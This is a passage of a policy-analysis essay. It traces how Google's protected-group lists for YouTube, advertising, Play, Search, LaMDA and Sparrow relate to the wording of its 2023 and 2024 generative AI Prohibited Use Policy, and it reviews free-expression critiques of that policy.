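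The length of the list is the weaker part of this objection. Article 20(2) sets a minimum for states, so a rule can cover more groups without breaching it. Article 19(3) requires restrictions to be necessary but does not limit how many groups they protect. If it is necessary to ban calls for violence against a religious minority, it is hard to see why the same ban would be unnecessary for Dalits. But if a prohibition is too broad, as the ban on stereotypes may be, a longer list extends the problem to more groups.

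Wider lists also have support at the United Nations, whose 2020 guidance defines hate speech by religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender "or other identity factor". This open list is potentially broader than YouTube's fourteen attributes, and "descent" in UN usage includes caste. The definition is guidance for UN staff and doesn't require anyone to ban everything it covers, but it shows that UN bodies don't treat the three grounds in Article 20(2) as the only ones that matter. In his foreword to Shanmugavelan's report, Fernand de Varennes, then the UN's special rapporteur on minority issues, went further, calling for caste to be a protected characteristic in all international covenants on human rights and hate speech.

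A more practical argument is that hate speech can itself reduce free expression. Laxman Yadav, a professor at the University of Delhi, told Kain and colleagues that when he argues for the rights of marginalised people online, opponents humiliate him over his surname instead of answering him. Other activists told Shanmugavelan that they had stopped posting photographs or family details. A short list of protected groups protects the speech of their abusers, but if enough Dalits leave the site, fewer people can speak overall. It is unknown how often YouTube's rule prevents this, because the evidence comes from interviews, not from measurements of who stays.

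YouTube's defenders can also reply that the Covenant binds states, not companies. A government can fine or imprison a speaker, whereas YouTube can only remove his video and close his channel, after which he may publish elsewhere. A private platform is therefore free to set stricter rules than a legislature could. This answers the claim that YouTube is breaking human-rights law, but not the claim that its rules are unwise. YouTube has about 2.5 billion users, so a speaker it bans can lose most of his audience. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which aren't binding, companies should also respect human rights. YouTube could also remove caste from its list as freely as it added it, without a vote or a court's approval.

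The objection is strongest against the ban on denying events. Laws against denial make the state a judge of historical truth, and YouTube's rule gives its moderators a similar role for any event they consider well documented. Moderators can also remove the wrong videos. On the day of the announcement, YouTube took down two videos by Ford Fischer, an independent journalist who documents activism and extremism, and emailed him six minutes later that he could no longer earn money from his channel. Youn (2019) reported the case for ABC News in *Journalist, teacher get caught up in YouTube's struggles with hate speech*. YouTube's context exception allows documentary material, but a moderator still has to recognise it, and a shorter list of protected groups wouldn't have made that easier.

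## Other Google wordings that AI policy writers could draw on before 2023

When Google published its first rules for generative AI in March 2023, it already had lists of protected groups for advertising, apps and Search, as well as YouTube's. It also had a set of AI principles and written rules for an experimental chatbot. Some of these other texts repeat parts of YouTube's list, so a phrase that an AI policy shares with that list may have come from one of them instead.

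### The publisher-policy list and its relatives

Sites that carry Google's ads have to follow its *Dangerous or derogatory content* policy, which covers content that incites hatred against people, promotes discrimination against them or "disparages" them because of any of nine attributes: race or ethnic origin, religion, disability, age, nationality, veteran status, sexual orientation, gender and gender identity. The list also includes any "other characteristic that is associated with systemic discrimination or marginalization". The page is undated, but a copy from December 2025 has this text.

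Most of the list goes back to the 2005 advertising rules, and YouTube probably took its own 2008 list from them. Veteran status in a later Google text could therefore come from either the advertising policies or YouTube's.

Before Google added the catch-all, its rule barred ads on content that "incites hatred or promotes violence" against groups, including veterans, according to the commercial blog cool.co. MarTech's *Google expands AdSense hate speech policy, launches page-level ad removal capabilities* describes the change. The name of an image in the article contains the digits 042617, so Google probably made the change around 26 April 2017. Some advertisers had stopped buying ads the month before, after theirs appeared beside extremist content.

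MarTech describes the revision as lowering the high bar of showing that content promotes violence. The old text also covered inciting hatred, so the bar was not quite that high, but disparagement is easier to show than either. The penalty is also milder than YouTube's, because a publisher can lose the ads on one page while the page stays online.

An early version of the rule for Google Play, the company's app store, quoted in an undated NDTV report, had the same seven entries as YouTube's 2008 list, in the same order. The current version, in Google's *Inappropriate Content*, has the publisher policy's nine attributes, then caste and immigration status, then the catch-all. Google's *Policy announcement* (2022) dates the addition of caste and immigration status to 6 April 2022, almost three years after YouTube had both.

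The announcement also suggests that Google may apply a catch-all more narrowly than its wording allows. Caste is a clear case of systemic discrimination, so an open list should already have covered it. Yet Google put the change among its policy updates, not under "New examples and clarifications", a separate heading for edits that it said didn't affect enforcement. If Play's catch-all was in force by then, Google apparently hadn't been relying on it for caste.

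Google Search also has the publisher list, in its policies for features such as information panels and predicted searches. There, Google mentions caste and immigration status only as examples of the catch-all, along with refugee status, "the impoverished, and the homeless". The entry's label gives March 2023, the month of the first Prohibited Use Policy, as the date of the last update, but doesn't show what changed. The examples could be older, since Search Engine Roundtable's *All Of Google Search Content Policies In One Place* (2021) shows that Google had a Search policy on hateful content by June 2021. Google's *Community Guidelines for user generated content on Search* include the same examples, but an undated version of such rules on Google's Chinese site has the list without them.

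These wordings show signs of having been copied from one another. Older versions put gender straight after disability, as in Play's early rule and in the list for predicted searches that Search Engine Journal reproduces. Newer ones put it after sexual orientation. Google's *Hate Speech and Violent Behavior*, a rule for the Chrome Web Store, has gender in both places, and has "systematic" where the other texts have "systemic". Somebody seems to have joined the start of an older list to the end of a newer one. If an AI policy repeated a mistake of this kind, that would be strong evidence of copying.

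The guidelines for search raters, who assess the quality of Google's results, combined YouTube's list with the publisher list. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Search Quality Raters Guidelines On October 19th* quotes a passage on groups of people before and after an update that was most likely made in 2021. The old passage listed the publisher policy's nine attributes, while the new one lists all thirteen of YouTube's entries, including "victims of a major violent event and their kin", followed by the catch-all about systemic discrimination.

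| Google text | Caste | Immigration status | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher policy | Absent | Absent | Copy of December 2025 |
| Search raters' guidelines | Named | Named | 19 October, probably 2021 |
| Google Play | Named | Named | Announced 6 April 2022 |
| Search features | Example | Example | March 2023 at the latest |
| User content on Search | Example | Example | Undated |
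| Chrome Web Store | Absent | Absent | Undated |

In a March 2021 report, Shanmugavelan credited Google, separately from YouTube, with adding caste. None of the dated texts is early enough to be the one he meant. He may have meant Google's undated glossary entry *Hate speech*, which names caste but not immigration status.

Of these texts, only the raters' guidelines list victims of violent events as a group. The publisher policy instead treats the claim that victims' families are actors as harassment, and Play's "Sensitive Events" rule covers denying a major tragedy. An entry for victims in a list of groups therefore still suggests that the wording came from YouTube, directly or through the raters' guidelines.

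### "Sensitive characteristics" in the AI Principles

In June 2018 Google announced seven principles for its work on AI, which Digital Watch's *AI at google* (2018) summarises. The second principle, on unfair bias, appears in full in Google's *AI Principles* and commits Google to avoiding "unjust impacts on people, particularly those related to sensitive characteristics". It gives race, ethnicity, gender, nationality, income, sexual orientation, ability, and political or religious belief as examples, so the list is not exhaustive.

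The principle covers how Google's own systems treat people. A lending model that turned down applicants from one ethnic group would violate it even if the model produced no hateful text. This probably explains why the principle lists income, which matters a great deal in automated decisions. The principle also lists political belief, and neither category appears in YouTube's list or the publisher policy's. The principle doesn't mention age, caste, immigration status, veterans or victims of violent events.

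Google repeated the same characteristics in its *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) and its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022), and a copy of Google's page from 15 January 2025 still lists them. The list was therefore current when Google wrote the Prohibited Use Policy, whose first version refers to "sensitive or protected characteristics". In February 2025, too late to affect either version of the policy, Google replaced the principles with a text that keeps the aim of avoiding unfair bias but no longer lists any characteristics.

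### Perspective's "identity attack"

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, offers website owners a tool called Perspective for finding abusive comments. According to Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, the software scores a phrase for its perceived impact on a conversation. It can give separate scores for toxicity, insults, threats, identity attacks and several other kinds of abuse. Jigsaw calls these measures "attributes", but they are unrelated to the protected attributes in a hate-speech policy.

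The documentation of garak, a program for testing language models, reproduces Perspective's definition of an identity attack as "Negative or hateful comments targeting someone because of their identity." The definition doesn't list any identities. If a commenter wrote that people of a certain caste are dirty, a YouTube moderator in 2022 could find caste on YouTube's list and then ask whether the comment promoted hatred. Perspective would give the comment a score between 0 and 1, and the owner of the website would decide what score was high enough to remove it. Whether hostility to veterans gets a high score depends on how the model was trained to recognise identity, which the definition doesn't explain.

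This wording matters for the later AI documents because Google's one-line description of hate speech for developers also starts with negative comments "targeting" identity.

### The LaMDA rules of January 2022

LaMDA was a family of language models that Google built for conversation. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) lists the "safety objectives", the rules Google used to judge whether the models' responses were safe. Three American crowdworkers checked each response against these rules, and Google used the results to train a classifier that removed unsafe responses before a user saw them.

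The second objective is about unjust impacts on people. It lists thirteen characteristics, including caste, immigration status, veteran status and being a victim of a major violent event.

| | YouTube, from 2019 | LaMDA, January 2022 | Search raters, probably October 2021 |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age | Age | Age |
| 2 | Caste | Caste | Caste |
| 3 | Disability | Disability | Disability |
| 4 | Ethnicity | Ethnicity | Ethnicity |
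| 5 | Gender identity and expression | Gender identity and expression | Gender identity and expression |
| 6 | Nationality | Nationality | Immigration status |
| 7 | Race | Race | Nationality |
| 8 | Immigration status | Immigration status | Race |
| 9 | Religion | Religion | Religion |
| 10 | Sex/gender | Sex/gender | Sex/gender |
| 11 | Sexual orientation | Sexual orientation | Sexual orientation |
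| 12 | Victims and their kin | Victims | Veteran status |
| 13 | Veteran status | Veteran status | Victims and their kin |

LaMDA's list has immigration status and victims out of alphabetical order, just as YouTube's does, which is very unlikely to be chance. The raters' guidelines put both entries in alphabetical order, so they are an unlikely source for LaMDA's list. The only substantive change from YouTube's list is that LaMDA's drops the victims' kin.

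Several of the prohibitions also match. One forbids alleging that a group is superior in order to justify "violence, discrimination, segregation, or exclusion", and YouTube's June 2019 announcement lists the last three nouns in the same order. Another forbids denying that a "well-documented, violent event" took place, though the LaMDA team classified this as misinformation.

Thoppilan and colleagues instead say they derived the objectives from Google's AI Principles. The second objective opens with the principle's wording about unjust impacts and "sensitive characteristics", then adds "associated with systemic discrimination or marginalization", the phrase from the publisher policy's catch-all. After "such as", it lists YouTube's thirteen entries in place of the AI Principles' own examples, omitting income and political belief. The sentence therefore combines wording from three Google documents,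 and "such as" turns YouTube's closed list into an open one.

The objectives contain other borrowed wording. They forbid "theories about a protected group possessing negative characteristics", a phrase that also appears among the Google Play examples in Android Central's undated article *Play Store adds new rules for sexual content, hate speech, and marijuana*. The objectives use the term "protected group" only here and never define it, which suggests that someone pasted the phrase in. The rule on dangerous content shares more than thirty consecutive words with the policy for Search features.

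Google last updated the Search entry on dangerous content in September 2022, after the LaMDA paper came out, so either could be the source of the wording they share. The direction of copying is clear for the list of groups, because YouTube had published it two and a half years before the paper. The LaMDA team may have taken the list from an internal Google document instead of the help page, but such a document would still have had YouTube's entries in the same order.

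By January 2022, fourteen months before the first Prohibited Use Policy, Google researchers had therefore included YouTube's list in their rules for a chatbot, LaMDA. This doesn't mean that the policy's drafters used the list. The LaMDA rules applied to the model's answers, not to its users, and researchers wrote them, whereas lawyers or policy staff probably wrote the policy. Thoppilan and colleagues also describe their rules as illustrative and expect later work to change them.

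It is harder to say how much protection the list gave, because the paper has no separate results for caste or any other attribute in the list. All the annotators were in the United States, and the Dalits whom Kain and colleagues interviewed described caste abuse that outsiders would miss. Many crowdworkers may have known that caste was on the list but been unable to recognise a caste-based insult.

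### Sparrow's rule without a list

In September 2022, DeepMind, an AI laboratory with the same parent company as Google, published 23 rules for a chatbot called Sparrow in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022). The rule on identity forbids "negative or hateful comments targeting someone because of aspects of their identity", such as where they are from or how they look. Two other rules forbid stereotypes about groups and subtle bias against "historically marginalised groups". None of the rules mentions caste, immigration status, veterans or victims of violent events.

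The first eight words of the identity rule also appear in Perspective's definition. Glaese and colleagues cite academic classifications of harmful language for their rules on hate and harassment, and don't mention Perspective there. Both texts may share a source. Still, the match suggests that this way of defining hatred, without a list, was in use by September 2022. Perspective's definition alone can't establish that because it is undated.

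Sparrow's rules had to be short because of how DeepMind used them. A participant saw one rule, tried to lead the chatbot into breaking it, and then judged whether it had. Glaese and colleagues wanted each rule to make sense quickly and without context, and thirteen attributes would have made that harder. Of the 547 ratings for the identity rule, 15% recorded a violation. This isn't an estimate for ordinary use, because the ratings cover several versions of the model and many conversations designed to provoke it.

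The team knew the LaMDA paper, since they write that their rules "resemble" its safety objectives. So they had YouTube's thirteen entries available and wrote a rule without them, most likely to make the raters' work easier. Google could have left YouTube's list out of the Prohibited Use Policy in the same way.

### Telling the sources apart

Caste has lost some of its value as evidence. In an AI rule from 2020 it would have pointed strongly to YouTube, but by March 2023 Google also had it in the rules for Play and Search and in the LaMDA objectives. Veteran status was never much help, because nearly every Google list has it. Other features are more specific:

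- "Sensitive characteristics", or a list with income or political belief, points to the AI Principles.
- "Negative or hateful comments targeting" someone's identity points to Perspective, or to Sparrow if "aspects of" comes before "their identity".
- "Disparages", with nine attributes and a catch-all about systemic discrimination, points to the publisher policy. If caste and immigration status come just before the catch-all, Play is the better match, and if the homeless are among the examples, Search is.
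- Immigration status straight after race, with victims before veterans, points to YouTube's list as it stood from 2019. If the victims' kin are missing, the text may have come by way of LaMDA.

The catch-all needs the most care because the raters' guidelines and LaMDA include it alongside entries that are also on YouTube's list. If a later AI policy forbade hatred on grounds of "race, caste, veteran status or any other characteristic associated with systemic discrimination", all of that wording could come from Play, the raters' guidelines or LaMDA. YouTube's page would be the least likely direct source because its list has no catch-all.

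## Google's Prohibited Use Policy: the text of March 2023 and the revision of December 2024

The first Prohibited Use Policy contains only one of the clues that distinguish Google's older lists. In March 2023 Google banned content with "unfair or adverse impacts on people", particularly impacts connected with "sensitive or protected characteristics", and the phrase "sensitive characteristics" comes from its AI Principles. Google removed this line when it revised the policy in December 2024, and the current text doesn't refer to people's characteristics.

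| Subject | 14 March 2023 | 17 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hatred | Content that "promotes or encourages hatred" | Content that facilitates "Hatred or hate speech" |
| Adverse impacts | Content that may have "unfair or adverse impacts on people" | No such line |
| Automated decisions | Any in domains that affect "material or individual rights or well-being" | Those with a detrimental impact on individual rights "without human supervision in high-risk domains" |
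| Context exception | Sexual content only | The whole policy |
| Exception for public benefit | None | Where "harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public" |

### The ban on hatred

The 2023 text lists hatred as one of seven examples of content that may harm individuals or a group. In the revision, Google made it the first example under a heading on "sexually explicit, violent, hateful, or harmful activities". Neither list is exhaustive, so Google can also act against hateful content that the example on hatred doesn't quite cover.

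The 2024 wording is probably broader. Content promotes or encourages hatred if it tries to make other people hate, whereas "hate speech" usually also covers abuse that isn't meant to persuade anyone. Suppose a man asks Google's chatbot for a page of insulting names for Roma, only for a private joke. Under the 2023 text, he could argue that he wasn't promoting hatred. His case is weaker under the revised text because most definitions of hate speech cover slurs, though he still has some room to argue because Google doesn't define the term.

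Google also extended the rule on hateful content from generating it to "generating or distributing" it. The 2023 policy mentioned distribution in connection with spam, personal information and misinformation, but not hatred. Someone who forwards a hateful picture that another person made with Gemini may therefore now break the rule. However, the restrictions apply to a user's interactions with generative AI in Google's products, and forwarding a finished picture might not count as one.

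The change from "promotes or encourages" to "facilitates" matters little. Google put "facilitates" before a list of four items instead of choosing a verb for each, so "facilitates hatred" looks like a by-product of that layout.

The 2024 revision moved the rule further from YouTube's definition, under which hate speech "promotes violence or hatred against individuals or groups". The 2023 line shared the words "promotes" and "hatred" with that definition, but the 2024 version drops "promotes". The shared words were weak evidence of borrowing, since other AI companies used similar wording. The Future of Free Speech's *Annex I, II, III* (2024) reproduces the policies of six chatbot companies as of 8 January 2024. Cohere banned "promoting hatred", and OpenAI banned content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate based on identity".

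### The deleted line on adverse impacts

The line on adverse impacts covered far more than hatred. An employer who used Google's chatbot to write a job advertisement for "young, energetic graduates" could put off older applicants without hating anyone, and age is a protected characteristic under British law. An impact didn't have to involve a protected characteristic, because the line covered unfair or adverse impacts on people in general and mentioned characteristics only after "particularly".

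Read literally, the line banned a lot of ordinary writing. An accurate review of a dirty restaurant has an adverse impact on its owner, and the line covered even content that only "may" have such an impact. Google can't have enforced this as written. That would have been a good reason to delete or narrow the line, but Google gave no reason and didn't mention the deletion when it announced the revision.

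The Future of Free Speech reproduces the line under the heading "Hate-Speech Policies", together with the neighbouring lines on self-harm and on tracking people without their consent. The organisation may just have copied the whole list, so the heading may not show that outside readers took the line for part of Google's rules on hatred.

Every item in the 2023 policy except the line on adverse impacts has a recognisable successor in the revision. Google moved self-harm to the section on dangerous and illegal activities, for instance, and replaced the line on personally identifying information with a wider one on violating other people's rights.

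Other headings in the 2024 text may still forbid parts of what the 2023 standard for unfair treatment covered. If the job advertisement is illegal where the employer works, the employer breaks the ban on violating applicable law. If it is legal there, Google would have to treat it as one of the "harmful activities" in the third heading, or argue that it violates somebody's rights. The answer now depends much more on the country's law than it did in 2023, when Google had its own standard, however vague.

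### Whether the clause on automated decisions replaced it

Google already had a clause on automated decisions in 2023, oddly placed among examples of content "intended to misinform, misrepresent or mislead". For 21 months the policy contained both that clause and the line it can seem to replace, so Google evidently didn't think then that one made the other unnecessary. The clause can look like a replacement because it concerns decisions about jobs, housing and insurance, where discrimination does much of its damage.

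In the revision, Google moved the clause to the section on dangerous and illegal activities and narrowed it. The clause now bans only decisions that have a "material detrimental impact on individual rights" and are made "without human supervision". The seven domains are the same, in a different order.

A landlord who lets Google's software reject every applicant with a Muslim name, without anyone checking the results, violates both versions of the clause. If he reads and approves each rejection, the 2024 version no longer applies, although the applicants are no better off. Neither version applies if he has the software write a notice telling Muslims not to apply, because the software is then producing text rather than making a decision. The line on adverse impacts covered all three cases.

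The clause also applies regardless of whether the people harmed belong to a particular group. A landlord whose unsupervised software rejected tenants at random would violate it if the rejections materially harmed their rights. It therefore replaces the deleted line only where discrimination takes the form of an unsupervised automated decision.

TechCrunch's *Google says customers can use its AI in ‘high-risk’ domains* (2024) presented the new wording as a clarification that customers may automate such decisions with a human in the loop. All Global News' *Google AI in High-Risk Domains* gives a fuller account of that article, but it is a rewrite and so a weaker source. According to this account, the earlier terms seemed to prohibit automating such decisions completely, but Google told TechCrunch that it had always allowed this under human supervision. If that is accurate, Google's written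 rule in 2023 was stricter than the rule it applied, and the same could have been true of the line on adverse impacts.

### Google's statement that nothing changed

Google said in its announcement that the update "does not introduce any new policies, nor change how we enforce them". Read literally, the first claim is compatible with the deletion, which removed a prohibition rather than adding one.

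The 2024 text mentions non-consensual intimate imagery and misleading claims about democratic processes and harmful health practices, which the 2023 text didn't. Google could argue that the older, broader bans on harmful and misleading content already covered these. But the announcement also presents phishing and malware as something Google was now "explicitly stating", although both words were already in the 2023 policy. The announcement is therefore not a reliable guide to which parts of the text are new.

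The claim about enforcement is harder to test. Suppose Google had restricted an account in 2024 because its owner generated unfair but not hateful content about a protected group. After the deletion, Google would have to either leave such an account alone, which would be a change in enforcement, or restrict it under a different line. If Google never restricted anyone on this ground, its claim is true, but the 2023 policy contained a prohibition that Google didn't apply. Google's help page about enforcement has no figures that would show which of these happened.

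The press didn't test the claim either. Li's *Google simplifies Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* reported on the day of the update that neither the policies nor their enforcement had changed. Search Engine Journal's *Google Refreshes Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* described the update as clarifying the rules "without adding new restrictions", a more modest claim than Google's and easier to defend. Neither article mentioned the deleted line. Both were probably based mainly on the announcement, so their agreement with Google adds little evidence for its claim.

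Google most likely saw the revision as tidying and dropped a line that it wasn't using or thought other lines covered. The deletion still matters to users, because someone accused of producing biased but not hateful content can point out that the policy no longer explicitly forbids it.

None of the help page's five examples of misuse comes from the third heading of the revised policy, which covers sexual, violent and hateful content. Each of the other three headings supplies at least one. This may mean that Google mostly detects fraud, privacy violations and attempts to get round its safety filters, or only that these are easier to describe in a line, so the examples don't show how seriously Google takes hatred. The page also doesn't show how Google enforced the policy before the revision. It repeats the first heading of the 2024 text almost word for word, so Google probably wrote it at the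 time of the revision or later.

### The context exception

YouTube had a context exception for hate speech by June 2019. In the FAQ on that month's revision, it told creators it might allow content that included hate speech if the primary purpose was, for example, educational or documentary. Google's *A look at how we treat educational, documentary, scientific, and artistic content* (2020) lists the relevant factors, including a video's title, its description, and the context in its sound or images. Google gave a documentary as its example for hate speech, and explained that an anti-bullying campaign could show insults aimed at minors if the minors were actors or their identities were hidden.

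According to a YouTube help page, the company first checks whether a video breaks a rule, then assesses exceptions case by case. Adding context doesn't guarantee an exception.

In its AI policy of March 2023, Google allowed for context only in the ban on sexually explicit content, which did not include "content created for scientific, educational, documentary, or artistic purposes". A historian who wanted Google's chatbot to imitate an antisemitic leaflet from the 1930s for an exhibition had no exception to rely on, although he would have had one if he had shown an original leaflet in a documentary on YouTube. The 2024 policy removed this difference by allowing that Google "may make exceptions to these policies" on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, whatever the subject.

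For sexual content, however, the change weakened users' position. An artist's nude drawing was outside the ban by definition in 2023, but now it may be banned unless Google makes an exception. The exceptions clause is so general that, as written, it extends to child sexual abuse material, where Google can hardly intend to allow anything. Google therefore decides the clause's real limits, and Li noted at the time that the company "doesn't get more specific".

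In the announcement, Google described the exception as covering "educational, artistic, journalistic or academic use cases", but the policy mentions neither journalism nor academic work. To qualify for the exception, a reporter who tests whether Gemini will write hateful text would have to call her work documentary or argue that it benefits the public.

Context is also harder to judge in a prompt than in a video. A YouTube moderator can watch the whole film, hear the narrator condemn the leaflet and read the description. A person who asks a model for the leaflet may give no context except a claim that it is for a museum, which anyone could make. The policy doesn't explain how to request an exception in advance, and the help page on enforcement offers an appeal only after Google has restricted the account. Even a user with an excellent reason can't make the model answer, because Google's guidelines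 for what the Gemini app should produce are a separate document.

The exception is the part of the policy closest to YouTube's wording. In its leaflet with figures for late 2020, YouTube wrote, "We may make exceptions to our policies", and named a "compelling educational, documentary, scientific, or artistic purpose" as the condition. The 2024 AI policy has the same opening, with "these" in place of "our", and lists the same four adjectives in the same order. The adjectives alone could be a stock phrase, but Google's AI policy had put "scientific" first in 2023, and the revision changed the order to the one YouTube used.

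This makes it fairly likely that the wording came from YouTube, directly or indirectly. The route is uncertain because Google's *Content and Abuse Program Policy*, which covers its forum for AI developers, also allows for "educational, documentary, scientific, or artistic purposes". That page is undated, but it shows that Google used the four terms in this order outside YouTube, so the drafters need not have copied them from a YouTube page.

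### Public benefit, and a change at YouTube in the same week

The 2024 policy also allows exceptions where "harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public". YouTube's current hate speech rule has a similar exception for content with educational or other context, "including content that is in the public’s interest".

The dates of the published texts are evidence against Google having copied its AI exception from YouTube. Naidu (2025), in *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions*, reported that YouTube expanded on these exceptions in several of its policies, including the one on hate speech, on 4 December 2025, almost a year after Google published the exception for AI.

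YouTube's moderators had a public-interest exception well before then. The Star's *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025) reprints a New York Times report based on YouTube's internal training material. Until December 2024, YouTube removed a public-interest video if a quarter of its content broke the rules. On 18 December it raised the threshold to half. YouTube told moderators to lean towards leaving content up when "freedom of expression value may outweigh harm risk", and to refer doubtful cases to their superiors. It didn't announce the change.

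The training material included decisions YouTube had already made. In one, YouTube kept up a 43-minute video about hearings for Trump's cabinet appointees, although it contained a slur about a transgender person, because the video had only a single violation of the harassment rule. In another, a South Korean commentator imagined the country's former president in a guillotine. YouTube left the video up because most of it discussed the president's impeachment and arrest and because YouTube thought the wish was not feasible.

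Even with the wider exception, YouTube removed 192,586 videos for hateful and abusive content in the first three months of 2025, 22% more than a year earlier. Without the exception, the number might have been higher still.

YouTube's new threshold took effect one day after the date on Google's revised AI policy. The timing is weak evidence of a common decision, because YouTube said it updates its guidance continuously, and some change there would have fallen close to almost any date. Both changes came six weeks after a presidential election and involve weighing harm against a public good, but they did different things. YouTube altered a numerical threshold for videos about politics and society, which would make no sense for a one-line prompt, while Google added a general clause to a public document.

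The balancing formula in the AI policy also has an older, closer parallel in Google's AI Principles. According to Google's *AI Principles 2023 Progress Update* (2023), the company would go ahead with a technology that risked harm only if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". None of this rules out a common instruction from senior management, but nothing in the published accounts points to one.

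### The contracts around the policy

Google changed the terms that required people to follow the policy more often than it changed the policy. Under the Additional Terms of 14 March 2023, Google required users to be at least 18, forbade them to enter personal information such as names and phone numbers, and warned that the services used "experimental technology". In the version of 9 August 2023, Google dropped the word "experimental" and the fixed age limit, and replaced the ban on personal information with a requirement to follow each service's notices.

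Both versions contain the same sentence about the Prohibited Use Policy and the same statement that safety features block harmful content, "such as content that violates our Prohibited Use Policy". Google therefore linked its filters to the policy from the start, but did not say that the two defined hatred in the same way.

Since the main Terms of Service took over on 22 May 2024, the Additional Terms have bound only some business partners. The Additional Terms refer to the Prohibited Use Policy without specifying a dated version, so these partners probably have to follow the current one.

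In January 2024, Google's rule against promoting hatred was only in the Prohibited Use Policy. The Future of Free Speech's copy of the main Terms from that month has a passage on respecting others that forbids bullying, harassing, defaming and stalking people, but not promoting hatred against them.

Google also wrote separate policies for models it gives to developers, such as Gemma, a family of models that anyone can download, alter and pass on. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), dated 21 February 2024 and preserved in a database of software licences, repeats the March 2023 lines on hatred, adverse impacts and automated decisions word for word. Its only context exception is for sexual content, and it doesn't list any groups. Google added bans on defamation, on practising a profession without a licence and on misusing sensitive personal information.

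The Health AI Developer Foundations policy also contains all of this, including the additions, so its drafters most likely started from the Gemma policy and not from the general one. Google last modified the health policy on 14 November 2024, so one part of the company was still issuing the line on adverse impacts as a current rule 33 days before another part deleted it from the general policy.

This makes it less likely that Google decided against the line company-wide, though the health team may have copied an old text without discussing each clause. The line also has a clearer purpose in medicine. If a developer uses one of these models to assess photographs of skin and it misses more cancers in patients with dark skin, the results have an unfair impact related to race even if no one involved is motivated by hatred.

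The Gemma policy reaches further than most because anyone who distributes a model must bind their own users to the same restrictions. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026), last modified on 1 April, still contain this requirement and incorporate the Gemma policy for the models they list, although Gemma 4 has a separate licence. The terms link to the policy, which Google reserves the right to update, so they alone don't prove that the 2024 wording is still in force. If it is, developers who build on an older Gemma model must avoid unfair impacts related to protected characteristics, but no such rule applies to people who use the Gemini app.

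### Does an undefined term leave users guessing?

The main published criticism of Google's wording is that it doesn't make clear what counts as hatred. In *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, written for The Future of Free Speech, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024) examined the rules of six chatbots, including Google's. As in *Scope Creep*, they judged them against the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires a restriction on speech to be precise enough for people to regulate their conduct by it. Google has publicly committed to respecting human-rights treaties.

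Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama applied the standard using four questions that a UN special rapporteur had put to internet companies in 2019: which groups the rule protects, what harm justifies it, what kinds of hateful content it covers, and whether it exempts anyone, such as journalists who report on hatred. They found no answers in Google's policy or in any of the other five. Anthropic and Cohere did list protected groups, but Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama did not count the lists as answers because they were open-ended.

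They also argue that vague rules make companies easier to pressure. If an official privately presses Google to stop its chatbot from producing some kind of political content, Google can't point to a clear published rule and refuse. And they think chatbots need fewer restrictions than social media, because an answer goes only to the person who asked for it, so most limits should apply when somebody publishes the content. They probably underrate how much one person can produce with a chatbot, but their argument does raise the awkward question of why Google gives users a closed list of protected groups on YouTube, where content reaches the public, and only two undefined terms in private conversations with Gemini, where less harm is likely.

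Inflection stated on its safety page that its chatbot, Pi, should never discriminate against groups on any of eleven grounds. The Future of Free Speech reproduces them, and they are the first eleven entries of YouTube's 2019 list in the same order, including immigration status straight after race, with "sex/gender" shortened to "gender". Only victims and veterans are missing. So by January 2024 most of YouTube's list appeared in a competitor's published AI rules, while Google's own policy for users had none of it. Inflection's rule concerns what the model does, as the LaMDA rules did, so the LaMDA paper is a somewhat more likely source than YouTube's page. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama don't discuss Inflection's list, perhaps because it is part of a rule on discrimination and the company's separate rule on hatred names no groups.

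The December 2024 revision did little to address the criticism. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) repeated the assessment with eight companies, using documents from May and June 2025, and Google's policy again failed on all four questions. They noted that only Google mentioned exemptions, but gave it no credit because the clause was broad and didn't explain how Google would apply it. Only the French company Mistral passed on protected groups, with a closed list of eight attributes that includes caste. But Mistral's terms of service contain a different list that ends in "etc."

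Both studies also tested the chatbots. In January 2024, Google's chatbot produced what the researchers asked for in 46% of 28 prompts on controversial but lawful subjects. It did so for 70% of the requests for arguments but only 33% of the requests for Facebook posts. In 2025, a newer Gemini model responded to more than 90% of 64 prompts. The prompts and models were different, so the two figures don't measure a trend exactly, and Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama call the earlier test anecdotal. Still, Google's policy was about as vague in 2025 as in 2024, while the chatbot answered a much larger share of the prompts. Users could not have learned from the policy in either year what Gemini would write, but the vagueness evidently didn't force Google to refuse most controversial requests.

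One argument for a general term is that it adapts to different countries and products, which a list does not. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama themselves acknowledge that norms of tolerance differ between regions and that usage policies usually apply globally. YouTube had been in India for eleven years before it added caste to its closed list. A ban on "hatred" covers caste in India from the first day, and it covers hostility between clans or dialect groups elsewhere even if no one at the company knows that the division exists. The same words can also govern a chatbot, an image generator and a tool for programmers.

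This is a good argument against a closed list but a much weaker one against an open list, which would adapt just as well and tell users more. When Google announced the revision, it promised "clear examples" of unacceptable conduct. It gives examples elsewhere in the policy, including seven domains for automated decisions, but none in the line on hatred.

Flexibility also benefits Google more than its users. If Google decides that hostility to landlords is hate speech, or that hostility to veterans isn't, it can apply that decision without changing the policy's wording, whereas YouTube would have to edit its list of protected groups.

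Google names protected groups in the rules of its worldwide forum for AI developers, so it also cannot believe that doing so is impractical in a worldwide service connected with AI. The forum's rules define hate speech as content that, among other things, incites hatred against people on the basis of "their race or ethnic origin, religion" and further attributes. This wording follows the lists for publishers and Google Play, not YouTube's alphabetical one. A developer who posts a hateful message on the forum can therefore read which groups the rule protects, but the policy that applies to generating the same message with Gemini refers only to "hatred or hate speech".

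## The Gemini app guidelines and the phrase "legally protected characteristic"

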